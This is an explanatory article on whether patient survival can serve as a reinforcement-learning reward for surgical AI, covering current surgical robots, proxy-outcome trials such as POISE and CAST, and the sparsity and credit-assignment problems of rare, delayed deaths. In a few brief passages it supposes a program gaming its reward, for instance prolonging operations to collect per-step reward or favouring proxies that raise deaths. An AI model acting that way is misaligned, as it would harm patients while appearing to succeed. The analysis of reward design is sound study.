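# Patient survival as a success criterion for surgical AI, and the limits of outcome-based reward in medicine

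## What surgical AI decides and how a reward trains it

Surgical AI is software that learns from data and then takes part in surgical care by estimating a patient's risk, advising the people in the operating room or moving the instruments. Most of these systems learn to predict a result or copy an expert. In reinforcement learning, a program instead adjusts its choices to raise a numerical score, or reward, that people have to define. The patient's survival is an obvious candidate for surgery. How well it would work depends on which decisions the software makes and how a score that arrives weeks later can be used to adjust them.

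### The decisions in one operation

When an elderly patient with a weak heart comes to hospital with an inflamed gallbladder, a surgeon first decides whether to operate, and if so, whether to do it now or after a course of antibiotics. The surgeon then chooses between laparoscopic surgery, which uses a camera and long instruments passed through small ports in the abdomen, and open surgery through a larger incision.

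Decisions come faster inside the abdomen. Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026), in *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, follow the usual order for gallbladder removal. An assistant pulls the gallbladder up. The surgeon dissects the small triangle of tissue beside the liver where the gallbladder's duct and artery run, identifies both, and confirms the "critical view of safety", a clear view of those two structures and no others entering the gallbladder. The surgeon clips and cuts them only after confirming this view, then frees the gallbladder from the liver. Throughout, an anaesthetist chooses fluids and drugs to keep the patient's blood pressure stable.

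Somebody must also decide when to stop. Before operating on pigs, Liang and colleagues set three grounds for abandoning their method: unstable circulation, too poor a view or too little room to continue safely, and a limitation of the robot that prevented safe completion. In the second pig, some bile spilled and the liver bed bled, which required another decision. Suction and electrocautery were enough to treat these problems.

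*Decision analysis and reinforcement learning in surgical decision-making* (Loftus, Filiberto and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 7,905 members of the American College of Surgeons in which 9 percent reported a major error in the previous three months. These surgeons most often gave a lapse in judgement as the cause (32 percent).

### What the systems do in 2026

Before surgery, AI mostly predicts risk as a probability, and the surgeon and patient still make the decision. In the review by Loftus and colleagues, one intensive-care model gave a higher risk to a patient who would die in hospital than to one who would survive about 90 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the standard severity score. That is an improvement, but Loftus and colleagues point out that such predictions help most when the risk is unexpectedly very low or very high, and most patients fall in between.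 A probability of death also does not show which treatment would lower it.

*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists AI tools for both anaesthesia and surgery. During anaesthesia, an index warns of a coming fall in blood pressure, and other systems deliver drugs automatically. During surgery, video tools mark safe and dangerous zones for dissection or check whether the surgeon has reached the critical view of safety. The surgeon can ignore a coloured overlay on a screen, and ultimate responsibility for the patient stays with the surgeon or, depending on the situation, the anaesthetist. According to the review, AI has had a limited effect on surgery so far because developers have trained their models on too few cases, often only dozens.

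Robots that move surgical instruments attract the most attention, but those used in hospitals have very little autonomy. Reviewers grade their autonomy from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, report a count of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023. Of these, 86 percent were at Level 1, where the robot assists, and 6 percent were at Level 3 (conditional autonomy), the highest level any of them reached. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at Level 0, so reviewers evidently apply the lowest levels inconsistently. One of the more independent machines, the AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue by itself but follows a plan the surgeon has defined.

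In a laboratory test reported in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025), a robot completed the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal on eight out of eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. None of the eight were in its training data. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of the same phase, divides it into 17 tasks. In SRT-H, one program issues instructions in words, such as an order to move the left gripper closer, and a second turns each instruction into motion. Videos on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) show the first program correcting the second after the clip applier closed in on both tubes at once.

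Eight successes in eight trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31 percent (the one-sided 95 percent bound). The organs were outside the body, with no breathing or circulation, so the trials had no patients and could not measure survival.

The humanoid robots of July 2026 made no surgical decisions. In the two gallbladder removals in live pigs that Liang and colleagues published in *Nature*, a senior surgeon at a console controlled the robot's instruments throughout. Active console time fell from 56 minutes in the first case to 32 in the second, and the team had to position or recalibrate the robot eight times in the first and four in the second. People placed the clips by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes one of the operations as the work of two robots side by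 side, but according to the paper, a second robot held the camera and tissue only briefly in the first case, and human assistants did most of the rest. The experiment helps show whether a general-purpose body can hold surgical tools, but it provides little evidence about machine judgement.

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (September 2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues fixed motion sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a program on these recordings and ran it on four other live rabbits, using two robot arms and live electrosurgical current. It completed the removal in three of them, with 15 to 34 seconds of machine control in each. The surgeon placed the instruments, indicated by keypress which phase the operation had reached, and could take over at any moment. The keypress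 was necessary because the program meant to recognise the phase matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6 percent of control steps. In the fourth rabbit, a robot arm reached a joint limit and stopped before the learned program could act, and the team finished by hand.

Two reports from October 2026 show the range of current work. In *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) automated only the camera, which followed the surgeon's requests in tests on phantoms. Success rates ranged from 100 percent for simple commands such as "stop" to 50 percent for levelling the horizon. NDTV's *An AI Agent Just Performed A Brain Operation* relays a company founder's account of an AI agent that chose one of 19 gene therapies for an epileptic mouse, worked out where in the brain to inject it and controlled the injection rig. A human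 surgeon opened the skull, and a veterinarian approved every irreversible step. The choice of treatment is striking, but the account comes from the company itself, and nobody yet knows whether the therapy reduces seizures.

### State, action, policy and reward

*Reinforcement learning in surgery* (Datta, Li and colleagues, 2020) divides a reinforcement learning problem into four components, and the gallbladder operation provides an example of each.

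The *state* is what the system has to go on at a given moment: the patient's age and heart disease, the blood pressure, the camera image, the steps already done. An *action* is one of the choices open in that state, such as dissecting further, converting to an open incision or giving a drug. A *transition probability* describes how likely each next state is after a given action; further dissection may bring the duct into view, or cause bleeding. The *reward* is a number that the system receives after acting. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training changes the policy so as to make the total reward as large as possible. From time *t* onwards that total, called the return, is

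G(t) = r(t+1) + γ r(t+2) + γ² r(t+3) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the designers use an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result, and set it to 1 if the patient is alive on day 30 and 0 otherwise. With γ set to 1, the expected return of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the probability that the patient survives to day 30 after that action, provided the policy makes the later choices. If scar tissue hides the duct, the estimates might be 0.985 for dissecting further and 0.992 for converting to open surgery (invented figures), so the policy would convert.

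The estimates have to come from somewhere. A common method, Q-learning, corrects them after each observed step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Each update moves the estimate for a decision towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best next choice. A death on day 12 therefore lowers the estimated value of the last recorded decision first. Over many cases, the effect spreads back to the dissection and eventually to the choice to operate.

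A program that plays a board game can gather these cases by trying different moves. Medical researchers can't let a program experiment on patients, so they mostly use *offline learning*, which applies such corrections to records of past care. Datta and colleagues describe the best-known example, a 2018 intensive care study by Komorowski and colleagues. It used the records of some 96,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The researchers summarised each patient every four hours by 48 variables, sorted the summaries into 750 states, and computed a policy for doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward depended only on whether the patient died within 90 days, not on blood pressure.

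### Copying the expert or pursuing a score

Imitation learning dispenses with the reward. The training data are pairs of a state and the action an expert took in it, and the program adjusts its policy π to make those actions as probable as possible, that is, to maximise

Σ log π(expert's action | state)

summed over all the pairs. Whether the patient lived appears nowhere in this expression. The practical advantage is large, because every moment of a demonstration carries a lesson, whereas survival yields one result per patient. The price is that the program has no means of telling a good habit from a bad one if experts show both.

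The autonomous surgical robots described above learned by imitation. SRT-H learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some of them, the demonstrator deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover. The rabbit system learned from the 849 recordings, and the camera system of Rodriguez and colleagues from 235 short demonstrations. The humanoids needed no training for their operations because a person supplied the movements.

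Copying demonstrations more closely does not guarantee safer behaviour. When Yee and colleagues allowed more of their network to adapt to demonstrations on rabbit cadavers, its average error on held-out demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated operations in which an instrument strained too far against its entry port rose from 6 to 69 percent. With 16 episodes per version the percentages are rough, but the increase is hard to dismiss. The team therefore chose its design by its performance in the simulator. They scored progress through the operation as well as violations, because a policy that does nothing commits no violations. One rival model had few violations but never closed the instrument's jaws on tissue. A reward for surgery likewise has to account for both progress and violations.

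Surgical robots have been trained by reward, mostly in simulation. Yee and colleagues describe work by Long and colleagues, published in 2025, that trained policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then used them in a live animal for three assistive tasks: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips. STAR, an earlier robot that joined bowel in live animals, relied on engineered planning instead. Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies and found no report of a robot autonomously running a reward-trained policy in a living human. Training in simulation teaches only parts of an operation, and a simulator can score whether tissue moved to the right place but not whether a patient is alive 30 days after surgery.

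A system trained by reward could, in principle, make better decisions than the demonstrators do. Loftus and colleagues cite the board game Go, where a program that learned only by playing itself consistently beat a version that had used human games. Unlike Go, surgery lacks exact rules and its failures can harm patients, so the sepsis policy had to be learned from old records.

### Three uses of a survival figure

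How much weight a reported 30-day survival rate of 98 percent deserves depends on what it was used for.

In the sepsis work, survival was a *training reward*. The algorithm changed the policy in whatever way raised estimated survival. A rise during training shows that the optimisation worked on those records, but the policy's effect on new patients is still unknown.

Survival can also be a *test of a finished system*. Investigators hold the policy fixed, count the survivors and compare them with similar patients who had other care. They can use this test however the system was trained, including on a robot that learned by imitation. Yee and colleagues followed their four rabbits for a week, and all survived, including the one whose operation the team finished by hand. The result is reassuring about gross harm, but it does not distinguish the robot's work from a surgeon's, which was unlikely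 with only four animals and no comparison group.

Finally, a health authority may use survival as a *published measure* of hospitals or surgeons, who can respond, for instance, by turning away patients who are likely to die. *Evolving surgical teams* raises a similar worry that teams may become reluctant to take high-risk cases if AI continuously records surgeons' performance. If a hospital's published survival rate rises after it installs a surgical AI, the rise does not show that the AI improved survival, because the hospital may also have changed which patients it accepts.

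## Why survival is a strong criterion

Whether a patient counts as having survived an operation depends partly on how long they are followed. *In-hospital mortality* is the share of patients who die before leaving the hospital where they had the operation, however long they stay. *Thirty-day mortality* is the share who die from any cause, in or out of hospital, within 30 days of the operation. *Ninety-day* and *one-year mortality* are defined the same way over longer periods. The survival rate for each measure is 100 percent minus the mortality.

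Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's stomach because of cancer. A week later the new join in her digestive tract leaks, infection spreads, and she dies on day 40. Whether her operation counts as a success then depends on how long after surgery deaths are counted or, if the measure is in-hospital mortality, on whether she died in the hospital.

| Measure | Still in the same hospital on day 40 | Moved to a nursing home on day 25 |
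|---|---|---|
| In-hospital mortality | death | survivor |
| 30-day mortality | survivor | survivor |
| 90-day mortality | death | death |
| One-year mortality | death | death |

The choice also affects training. For the same decisions on this patient, the program receives the full reward of 1 if the outcome is measured at 30 days and 0 if it is measured at 90 days.

Many deaths caused by cancer surgery occur more than 30 days after the operation. In *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, Mizushima, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) followed 148,017 patients in Japan after seven types of cancer operation. They excluded operations that did not aim at a cure, so that they could treat every death up to day 210 as a result of the surgery. Of the 173 patients who died after removal of the gullet, only 67 died in the first 30 days. Depending on the operation,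 39 to 53 percent of the deaths occurred within 30 days, and 80 to 89 percent within 90 days.

The deaths that a 30-day count misses also differ from those it includes. Among patients who died after stomach surgery, Mizushima and colleagues found leaking surgical joins more often in those who died after day 30. Training a program on 30-day survival would therefore tend to give too little weight to preventing leaks. A one-year window, however, includes more deaths from the cancer itself or from unrelated illness. For major cancer surgery, 90 days looks like the better compromise.

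### The case for counting deaths

The case for survival rests on four claims. Nearly every patient cares about it, and recording it takes little judgement. A count of deaths includes harms that nobody thought to list, and it remains correct even if current medical theory is wrong.

Almost everyone who agrees to an operation wants to survive, but survival is not all they want. Someone with advanced cancer who has surgery to relieve a blocked bowel may care more about spending their remaining weeks at home than about living longer. Others survive but do not recover, and may not consider the operation a success.

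There is good evidence that deaths are easy to record. Lipitz‐Snyderman, Lavery and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults*, obtained 30-day deaths from the routine files of Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The files covered 340,489 cancer operations at 3,860 hospitals, and 2.4 percent of patients died within 30 days. Nobody had to read a chart and decide how serious a complication was. Deciding why a patient died does require judgement, which is a reason to count deaths from any cause. Someone also has to find out whether patients survived after going home, and Mizushima and colleagues had to exclude patients whose status on day 30 was missing.

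The other two claims need a different sort of evidence: treatments that improved the measure doctors were watching and still killed more patients.

### POISE: fewer heart attacks, more deaths

Surgery triggers the release of stress hormones, which raise the heart rate and blood pressure and so increase the heart's need for oxygen. Beta-blockers damp this response, so it was reasonable to expect them to prevent heart attacks around the time of an operation. Some small trials suggested that they did.

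*Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery (POISE trial)* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial that randomly assigned 8,351 patients at 190 hospitals in 23 countries to metoprolol, a beta-blocker, or a placebo. The patients were 45 or older, had or were at risk of arterial disease, and were about to have non-cardiac surgery. Treatment started two to four hours before the operation and continued for 30 days. The patients, the staff treating them and the clinicians who classified the outcomes did not know who was taking metoprolol.

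| Outcome at 30 days | Metoprolol (4,174 patients) | Placebo (4,177 patients) | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from a cardiovascular cause, or a heart attack or cardiac arrest that the patient survived | 244 (5.8%) | 290 (6.9%) | 0.84 (0.70–0.99) |
| Any heart attack | 176 (4.2%) | 239 (5.7%) | 0.73 (0.60–0.89) |
| Stroke | 41 (1.0%) | 19 (0.5%) | 2.17 (1.26–3.74) |
| Death from any cause | 129 (3.1%) | 97 (2.3%) | 1.33 (1.03–1.74) |

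The first row was the trial's main endpoint, and metoprolol reduced it. For every 1,000 patients treated, the investigators estimated 15 fewer heart attacks but eight more deaths and five more strokes. A program rewarded for avoiding the main endpoint would learn from these data to give the drug. If the reward were 30-day survival, the estimated return would be about 0.969 with the drug and 0.977 without it, so the program would learn to withhold it.

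Heart attacks were a reasonable outcome to track. In a later analysis of the same patients, those who had one had more than three times the odds of dying. Metoprolol reduced heart attacks, but it also made dangerously low blood pressure more common (15.0 percent of patients against 9.7 percent), and patients whose blood pressure fell that low had about five times the odds of dying. The investigators had not planned this analysis in advance, so it suggests a mechanism but does not establish it.

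Sepsis or infection was the only cause of death that was significantly more common with metoprolol, and few people listing the possible harms of a heart drug would think to include it. Devereaux and colleagues suggest that low blood pressure may have made infection more likely, or that the drug hid the fast pulse that warns staff of sepsis. Counting deaths captured this harm before anyone had an explanation for it.

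Survival only reflects harms that kill, though. Of the 27 patients on metoprolol who had a non-fatal stroke, 15 needed help with everyday activities or were incapacitated a week later or when they left hospital. A survival reward gives each of them the same reward of 1 as a patient who leaves hospital in good health.

The trial also shows that deaths are much easier to record than heart attacks. Only about a third of the patients with non-fatal heart attacks had symptoms. To find the others, the investigators needed scheduled blood tests and heart tracings, and a panel of clinicians to judge the results. But an outcome that is easy to record can still be recorded dishonestly. Audits uncovered fraud at nine hospitals in Iran and Colombia, and the investigators excluded all 947 patients concerned.

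POISE's finding on mortality rests on a difference of 32 deaths, and the interval around the hazard ratio only just excludes no effect. When Devereaux and colleagues pooled POISE with seven other trials, they found no significant effect on mortality. When they left out one small trial with an extreme result, the pooled risk of death was 29 percent higher with beta-blockers. That trial, DECREASE I, was stopped early in 1999 because it reported an overwhelming survival benefit, as *Quantity Over Quality* relates, and it helped make the use of beta-blockers around surgery an official measure of good care. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, notes the later controversy over the integrity of the DECREASE data. In the analyses at low risk of bias, it found higher mortality with beta-blockers after non-cardiac surgery, with one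 extra death for every 214 patients treated and one heart attack prevented for every 72. This supports POISE, but DECREASE I shows that a reported survival benefit can also mislead doctors.

A survival figure also needs a fair comparison. In *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*, patients taking beta-blockers had lower 30-day and 90-day mortality after hip fracture surgery than those who were not. The drug was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. POISE, unlike this study, excluded anyone already taking a beta-blocker, and starting the drug hours before surgery may be more dangerous than continuing it. An accurate count of deaths is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

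### CAST: when the proxy outcome had already improved

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is an even clearer case, though it tested drugs rather than surgery. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and those people are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore hoped that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent some of these deaths.

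Before random assignment in the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the investigators tried the drugs on each patient. To continue, a patient had to have at least 80 percent fewer extra beats and at least 90 percent fewer short runs of them. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 had their arrhythmia suppressed and were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

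The drugs had already suppressed extra beats, the proxy outcome, in every patient who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), against 22 of the 725 taking placebo (3.0 percent), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. A program rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have scored very well by choosing drugs that more than doubled the death rate.

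A second trial, SWORD, had a similar result to CAST. It tested d-sotalol, a rhythm drug that acts on a different electrical current, in similar patients. Its investigators also stopped early, with mortality of 5.0 percent on the drug and 3.1 percent on placebo (Lane and Tinker, 2017, *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*).

Philosophers disagree about the wider lesson, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes. Howick takes CAST to show that statistical evidence is a better guide to treatment than reasoning from mechanisms. Holman objects that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence on these drugs, so the case cannot justify such a general ranking. The argument for survival does not depend on who is right, because it needs only the number of deaths to be the same whether or not the theory behind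 the treatment is true.

Deciding which other patients a result applies to requires theory again. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the CAST findings from people with a past heart attack to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. The same problem would arise with surgical AI. Survival figures from gallbladder operations on otherwise healthy adults cannot, by themselves, show whether the same policy is safe in patients with liver disease.

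### Rewards grounded in consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes a general argument against training AI on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences. A cardiologist in the mid-1980s, for example, might well have rated encainide highly as a treatment for extra heartbeats. A system trained on such ratings learns to do what the raters approve of and cannot discover a better strategy that they undervalue, so their understanding limits its performance. Silver and Sutton instead want rewards "grounded" in the environment, meaning that they come from measured consequences.

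In one of the paper's health examples, an assistant connected to a person's wearable devices could follow their sleep, activity and diet for months. Its reward would combine signals such as resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, instead of an expert's marks for its advice. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting a consequence, such as when a patient rates their pain after taking a headache medicine. A doctor's opinion of the prescription would not be a grounded reward.

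When scar tissue hides the gallbladder's duct, a surgical program must decide whether to continue or convert to open surgery. A prejudged reward comes from a panel of surgeons who watch the video and grade that decision, while a grounded reward depends on whether the patient is alive on day 90. If surgeons habitually convert too late, the panel is likely to pass that habit on to the program, as demonstrations would in imitation learning. Only the grounded reward could teach the program to convert earlier.

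But a signal can be grounded and still be the wrong one to reward. In POISE, the average heart rate at discharge was 72 beats per minute with metoprolol and 79 with placebo, and more of the patients on metoprolol died. Resting heart rate is one of the signals Silver and Sutton propose, although they propose it for a fitness assistant and would combine it with others. Extra heartbeats are just as measurable. Silver and Sutton's argument is a good reason to prefer measured consequences to opinions, but it helps little in choosing which consequence to reward. POISE and CAST provide the stronger argument for choosing survival.

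Silver and Sutton propose a way to correct a badly chosen reward. The user states a goal, the system combines signals to match it, and the user's later feedback adjusts the combination. Silver and Sutton accept that this offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The method suits a fitness assistant much better than an operating room, because a patient who has died cannot give feedback.

The methods Silver and Sutton advocate have also succeeded largely in games, simulators and formal mathematics, where failure does little harm. AlphaProof, a mathematics program they cite, generated a hundred million proofs by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton note that real-world drug trials take time, and a surgical program rewarded for 90-day survival would have to wait three months for the result of each operation. People would still have to choose whether to measure survival at day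 30 or day 90, how much a disabling stroke should count, and which patients a program may learn on.

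## Why survival is a sparse signal

A program learns little from survival because each result takes a long time to arrive, death after surgery is rare, and one result covers all the decisions that came before it. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones. The difference matters in practice because collecting more records makes up for rarity but does not shorten the delay.

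### Rare deaths, late results, many decisions

In *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, Adiyeke, Liu and colleagues (2026) used University of Florida records to train a program to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) during major surgery. They rewarded it for avoiding low blood pressure and kidney injury, not for survival, but they also reported deaths. Their training set covered 34,186 operations, which they divided into 545,965 fifteen-minute intervals. At each interval, the program chose from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels.

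Within 30 days of these operations, 749 patients died (2.2 percent), or one for every 46 operations. The average operation had 16 intervals, each counted as one decision point, so there was about one death for every 730 decision points.

That ratio is only a rough guide. Adiyeke and colleagues excluded patients who died within 24 hours of surgery, whose deaths were probably the most closely connected to events in the operating room. But they also counted only decisions about fluids and vasopressors, and including the surgeon's decisions, such as whether to convert to open surgery, would raise the number of decisions per death.

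By day 90, 1,350 patients had died, 45 percent of them after day 30. The training set contains about 21 operations a day. A program rewarded for 90-day survival would have taken part in some 1,900 operations before the result of the first one arrived, and could have repeated the same mistake in all of them. Meanwhile, ward staff would have made many more decisions about each patient, such as when to order a scan or operate again.

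Survival also doesn't show which decisions were good. Pignatelli and colleagues use the term "dilution of credit" for problems in which many different courses of action lead to the same outcome. With 25 options at each of 16 intervals, there are about 2 × 10²² possible sequences of doses. Nearly all the sequences the Florida anaesthetists used ended with the patient alive on day 30.

### How much one operation can teach

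Information theory measures how much a result teaches in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If p is the probability of death, the average information gained by learning whether the patient survived is the binary entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

For a death rate of 2 percent, this gives 0.113 + 0.029, or about 0.14 bits per operation. Seven operations therefore provide about as much information as one coin toss, because patients nearly always survive, as expected. At the Florida death rate, the survival results of all 34,186 operations contain about 5,200 bits, or 650 bytes, roughly the size of a paragraph of plain text.

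When about 2% of patients die, one death provides as much information as almost 200 survivals. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, which is 5.6 bits for a death and 0.03 bits for a survival.

Logistic regression is a standard method for relating patients' characteristics to a yes-or-no outcome. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) shows that when the outcome is rare, the error in the estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of events, not the number of records. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends this result to more flexible models. Halving the error at the Florida hospital would require data on four times as many deaths, which at its usual pace means 18 years of operations instead of four and a half.

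Records of extra survivors add little information. In the simplest case of Wang's formula, keeping only ten survivors for each death raises the variance of the estimates by about 10 percent. Copying the records of patients who died, a common way to balance such data, adds no information and can make the estimates less precise. A policy would also have less and less to learn from as it made surgery safer, since at a death rate of 0.5 percent an operation yields only 0.05 bits of information.

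The 0.14 bits is an upper limit on what survival reveals about the operation, because much of that information concerns the patient's illness and later care. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning is hard when actions carry little information about the final result, not simply when most rewards are zero. In their example, adding the same constant to every reward gives the program feedback at every step, but the best policy stays the same and is no easier to find. In surgery, a positive constant could do harm, because operations vary in length and a program could collect more reward by prolonging them.

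The measure compares the distribution of results after one action with the distribution across all actions taken in the same state. In the invented example of the hidden gallbladder duct, the survival rate is 0.985 for dissecting further and 0.992 for converting. If surgeons choose each option half the time, the result of an operation carries 0.09 bits of information, of which only 0.0008 concern the choice. It would take more than 1,200 such operations to gather one bit about the choice.

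Language models are a useful comparison. They first learn to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the upper limit at about 16 bits of information per token. That is more than the survival results of 100 operations provide, although a well-trained model gains only a few bits from each token. When developers then train a model by outcome reward, it may have to produce tens of thousands of tokens for a single reward, as *bits per sample* describes.

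*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out to explain why reinforcement learning works for language models even though each attempt yields so little information. Its success is a fair objection to any argument that only counts bits. But a language model can attempt the same mathematics problem hundreds of times, and its developers can pick problems that it solves about half the time, so that each attempt yields about one bit. Surgeons can't repeat an operation on the same patient, and they wouldn't choose operations with a 50 percent death rate in order to learn faster.

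### How a final result reaches earlier decisions

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to distribute the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. The simplest method, *Monte Carlo* learning, waits for the result and assigns it to every decision. If the patient is alive on day 30, each of the 16 dosing decisions receives a 1; otherwise, each receives a 0. The program then averages the results for each action in each state over many operations.

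These averages are unreliable when deaths are rare. Adiyeke and colleagues grouped patients' conditions into 200 states, which makes 5,000 combinations of state and action. If the Florida intervals were spread evenly, each combination would have about 109 examples, of which an average of 2.4 would come from patients who died. Even if the choice of dose made no difference, about one combination in eleven would have no deaths by chance, and about as many would have five or more. In a typical state, around two of the 25 actions would therefore have no deaths, and a program selecting for the highest survival would choose one of them. Real records are even less informative, because anaesthetists rarely use some of the doses and all the intervals in an operation share one result.

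A common remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, usually the result expected in that state, from the actual result, so that the program learns only from the difference. If expected survival is 0.98, each survivor raises the score of the decisions in that operation by 0.02, and each death lowers it by 0.98. If a decision has no effect on survival, 49 survivors and one death cancel out exactly. One death more or fewer among 50 patients is therefore enough to make the program avoid or favour that decision. A baseline usually makes the estimates vary less without biasing them, according to Pignatelli and colleagues, but the program still has few deaths to learn from.

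*Temporal-difference learning*, the family of methods that includes Q-learning, corrects each estimate towards the one that follows it. Suppose an operation involves three decisions: to dissect further, to give fluid after some bleeding and to leave a drain. All three estimates start at 0.98, and each correction closes a tenth of the gap (α = 0.1, γ = 1). In this version, the program compares each estimate with that of the decision actually taken next. Of three patients who receive this same treatment, the first dies and the next two survive.

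| | Dissect further | Give fluid | Leave a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| After patient 1 (dies) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.882 |
| After patient 2 (survives) | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.894 |
| After patient 3 (survives) | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.904 |

The death immediately lowers the estimate for the drain by 0.098. It doesn't affect the estimate for the dissection until the third patient, and then changes it by only 0.001. If the dissection had injured the duct and caused the death, the program would still have attributed the death mostly to the drain. *RUDDER* (2018), which proposes a way to redistribute delayed rewards, notes that such rewards leave temporal-difference estimates biased for a long time, while Monte Carlo estimates vary more.

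*Eligibility traces* speed up the process. The program keeps a record of past decisions and applies each correction to all of them, with more weight on the recent ones. If the weight falls by 10 percent per interval, the first of 16 decisions receives about 21 percent of the correction made to the last. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that such methods treat closeness in time as a sign of cause. When a bowel join leaks and the patient dies on day 30, the surgeon may have made the join badly. If the record continued at fifteen-minute intervals on the ward, the surgeon's decision about the join would come 2,880 steps before the death, and its weight would be practically zero.

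*SpikeCredit* (September 2026) calls sparse rewards a fundamental challenge because many step-by-step explanations fit the same final result. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, summarises an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy from final results alone. The number of cases it needs grows with the cube of the number of steps, so doubling the decisions in each operation would multiply the cases needed by eight. The guarantee only covers problems with a suitable structure, and nobody has shown that surgery has one.

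### The same limit in human surgeons

Health authorities run into the same shortage of deaths when they try to judge surgeons. Suppose the average death rate for an operation is 2 percent and one surgeon's true rate is 4 percent. In 100 operations, this surgeon would expect four deaths, but the probability of two or fewer is

0.96¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.04 × 0.96⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.04² × 0.96⁹⁸ = 0.017 + 0.070 + 0.145 ≈ 0.23.

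A surgeon whose patients die at twice the average rate therefore has about a 23 percent chance of a record that looks average or better, and a surgeon with the average rate has a 14 percent chance of four or more deaths. The same uncertainty makes it hard for surgeons to tell from their own death rates whether a change of technique has helped.

The National Health Service in England began publishing individual surgeons' mortality rates in 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) used national figures for six procedures to calculate statistical power, here the chance that a surgeon with a given excess of deaths would stand out from normal variation. The table gives the results for five procedures. Expected deaths are the national rate multiplied by the typical number of cases.

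| Operation | National mortality | Typical cases per surgeon | Expected deaths | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stomach or gullet cancer | 4.5% (90 days) | 23 | 1.0 | under 20% at three times the national rate |
| Colon cancer | 3.0% (90 days) | 55 | 1.7 | about 20% at three times |
| Hip replacement | 0.4% (90 days) | 48 | 0.2 | under 20% at five times |
| Thyroid removal | 0.08% (in hospital) | 69 | 0.06 | under 20% at five times |
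| Obesity surgery | 0.07% (in hospital) | 75 | 0.05 | under 20% at five times |

A colon surgeon would need more than 200 cases in three years to give a 90 percent chance of detecting mortality at triple the usual rate. For thyroid and obesity surgery, Harrison and colleagues doubt that a whole career would provide enough cases to detect even five times the national rate. All but one surgeon across the six procedures were rated acceptable in the published figures, but this is weak reassurance because the figures would miss many poor performers. Harrison and colleagues recommend judging individual surgeons by more common outcomes and analysing rare ones mainly by hospital.

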